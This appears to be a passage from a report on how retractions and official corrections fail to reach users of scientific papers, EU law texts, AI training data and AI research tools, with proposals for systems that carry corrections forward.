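Some direct evidence supports labelling texts to show whether they are still current. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gave five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a label identifying it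 as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time.

That was an easy test, since the label practically gave the answer. But it shows that the larger models could use the information, so passing a status label along with a text is worthwhile. The labels were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what similar labels in training data would do.

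### How long people cite retracted papers

Retractions are the best-studied example of what happens when an official correction comes after a work is already in circulation. Most have nothing to do with AI, and journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, when the findings may be correct.

Older studies found that citations of retracted papers rarely mentioned the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi cites one from 2021 in which 5.4% of passages citing retracted papers mentioned it. In another, from 2020, 96% of later citations of a fraudulent trial did not mention that the trial had been retracted. Szakal, in *Retracting publications doesn't stop them from influencing science*, reports that 41% of papers citing that trial described it in detail without mentioning the retraction.

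Retraction reduces citations, according to Mohasel Arjomandi's comparison of 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with similar papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison group. That ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that, a total drop of nearly two-thirds. The retracted papers still averaged about two citations each in the second year. Some of the first year's citations were probably in papers already awaiting publication.

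Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a smaller study that found little evidence that retractions and editorial warnings affected how often a group of clinical trials was cited. The notices came years after publication, when many researchers had already cited the trials. Mohasel Arjomandi's result deserves more weight as a general estimate because it covers thousands of papers in many fields.

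Retracted papers vary widely in how much they continue to be cited. In a random sample, Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. They had 2,210 such citations in total, 637 of them to a single paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose more of their citations after retraction than little-known ones, probably because more people hear the news. Errors in little-known papers may therefore persist longer.

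### From retracted trials to treatment guidelines

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) carried out by hand something close to a full recall of retracted clinical trials. They started with 1,330 retracted trials, which had been cited 82,398 times in total, and found 847 systematic reviews that had used the trials' data in their calculations. They repeated 3,902 of those calculations without the retracted trials.

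The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of the calculations, for example from benefit to harm. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and both changed in 3.9%, so about 20% had at least one of these changes and most of the results held up. But 68 reviews had seriously distorted conclusions, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from them.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of affected systematic reviews published a correction after a trial was retracted.

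Researchers may keep citing retracted papers because they don't know about the retractions, and a large experiment tested part of this explanation. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024 they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group, and sent none about the other. Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in their email.

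Despite this, the two groups of papers received new citations at almost the same rate over the following year. The most likely reason is that new citations of a retracted paper usually come from people who have never cited it before and so got no email. The trial counted new citations, so it doesn't show whether the recipients corrected the papers they had already published.

### Old versions in training data

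A correction usually changes one official record. When the EU finds a mistake in a law, for instance, it publishes a separate notice and leaves the original publication as it was. Anyone who copied the original text has no reason to see the notice.

Gracia searched for such mistakes in a public dataset of EU law that developers use to train language models. Of the 2,082 mistakes the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were still uncorrected. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for "at least one year" instead of two. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the authority in charge or the scope of a rule.

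At least 124 of the mistakes also appeared on ordinary web pages, including 113 on pages outside EU sites. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying for the study, and a law student checked only the published examples, so the smaller counts are less certain than they look.

Models can repeat the uncorrected versions. When Gracia asked the five models about the 59 passages without showing them the text, they chose either the corrected or the uncorrected version in 127 answers, and 57 of those gave the uncorrected one. This doesn't prove that they learned the mistakes from the dataset, and a legal model trained on it showed no greater preference for the uncorrected text than the general model it was based on.

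Lawyers had likewise cited the faulty CorMedix opinion in another case before the judge withdrew it. When researchers last checked, no one had corrected even the original errors on the HAL leaderboard or in most of the papers where Topaz's team found fabricated references.

### Whether AI tools recognise retractions

Language models usually fail to identify retracted papers when they can't look them up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

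Their training data may be part of the reason. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them, the retraction isn't mentioned anywhere in the collection.

Models can also wrongly report that a valid paper has been retracted. Thelwall's three models rarely did, with at most 55 false claims of retraction across 34,070 valid papers. But Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list that included work by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his valid ones, compared with about 4.5% of valid papers by other people called J. Boldt. They seem to have relied partly on the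 author's reputation instead of the status of each paper.

A search helps only if it returns the paper's current status. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, put five questions about each of 15 retracted papers to nine free AI tools in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that aren't updated often enough.

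In MIT Technology Review's test of research tools, which beSpacific reposted, Elicit cited five of 21 retracted papers without a warning and Consensus cited 18. Consensus has since said that it lacked good retraction data until recently, so this fault may be fairly easy to fix. Papers that users upload are harder to handle. Tay calls these files a blind spot in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, because someone may have saved the PDF before the retraction.

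These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones with search may do considerably better.

### What would carry a correction to its users

A system that pushes corrections to users would need at least the following:

- a permanent identifier for every artifact and version, so that a notice reaches the users of the right one;
- a status that programs can read, with a date and a reason;
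- a record of who reused the artifact and how;
- alerts for people who have already used it and for anyone about to do so;
- somebody with a duty to respond and a public record of what they decided.

Much of this exists for scientific papers. Crossref, which registers DOIs, distributes the Retraction Watch database, and the index OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. Some reference managers, including Zotero, warn authors about retracted papers in their libraries. These warnings reach the next author before publication, which the emails in DeVito and colleagues' trial generally could not do. Developers could use the same data to remove or label retracted papers in training sets.

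Records of how people reused a paper are less developed. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that databases distinguish studies whose data went into a review's calculations from those that the review only mentions. If databases had recorded that distinction, Xu and colleagues could have gone almost directly to the 847 affected reviews instead of screening 82,398 citations.

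Software has a system closer to an automatic recall. When curators identify a malicious package, they add it to a public database in a format called OSV, and scanning programs check each project's list of packages against the database. Any project that runs the scan gets the warning, even if nobody knows where the project got the package name. But a curator has to find the problem first. When Hillah and colleagues looked up two packages that their program had flagged as suspicious, neither was in the database. The database may also never list an empty placeholder such as react-codeshift, because the package itself is harmless.

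After an alert, somebody still has to recheck the review, which can take a lot of work. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations. If authors published the data behind each review in machine-readable form, a program could repeat the calculation as soon as a journal retracted a trial. Judging by Xu and colleagues' results, the direction and significance would stay the same about four times in five, and the reviewers could concentrate on the rest.
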